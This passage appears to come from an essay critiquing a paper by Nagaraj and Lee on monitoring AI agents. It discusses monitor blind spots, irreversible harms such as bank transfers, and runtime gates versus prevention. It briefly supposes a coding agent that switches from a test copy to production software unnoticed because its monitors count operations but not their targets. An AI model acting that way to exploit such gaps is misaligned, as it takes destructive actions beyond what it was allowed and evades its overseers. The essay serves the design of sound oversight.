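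Monitoring a model more often doesn't help if the readings omit the fact a decision depends on. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record their targets. The agent could switch from a test copy of the software to the main version without changing the count, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the switch.

The Boston customer's case also has a deadline, because the airline can correct the booking only until the morning flight leaves at about seven the next day. A reviewer who looks up the arrival time that evening can still save the trip. A weekly audit may help later customers, but it will probably come too late for this one.

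### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger claim about irreversible harm, such as a bank transfer that nobody can recall. They treat it as an event that takes no time and occurs at an average rate $\Lambda$. The probability of at least one such event in a period of length $T$ is:

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

The formula has no terms for monitors, thresholds or response times. The paper concludes that no runtime policy can reduce the risk and that only prevention can, such as removing the agent's ability to make transfers.

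This follows from the stated assumption that no runtime control affects how often the event occurs. But a gate that blocks a transfer before it leaves the bank can make the event less common. Suppose an agent would make one ruinous transfer every thousand days on average. Without a gate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31 percent. If a gate independently stops 99 percent of these transfers, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

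Part of the disagreement is about terms. Nagaraj and Lee count confirmation steps and settlement delays as prevention because these change what the agent can do. They also mention the hard limits that trading desks apply to each order before sending it. Such a limit is a gate, since software checks every order at runtime. Elsewhere, they list human approval that delays an action as a runtime intervention, which is hard to reconcile with a claim about every runtime policy.

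Their conclusion does hold for monitors that can only react after an action. It also matters when a gate can't distinguish ruinous transfers from legitimate ones, because it will then let some of the ruinous ones through. The operator can then cap the amount, add a delay during which someone can cancel, or remove the model's ability to make transfers. For instance, the airline could let its assistant prepare large refunds but have staff issue them.
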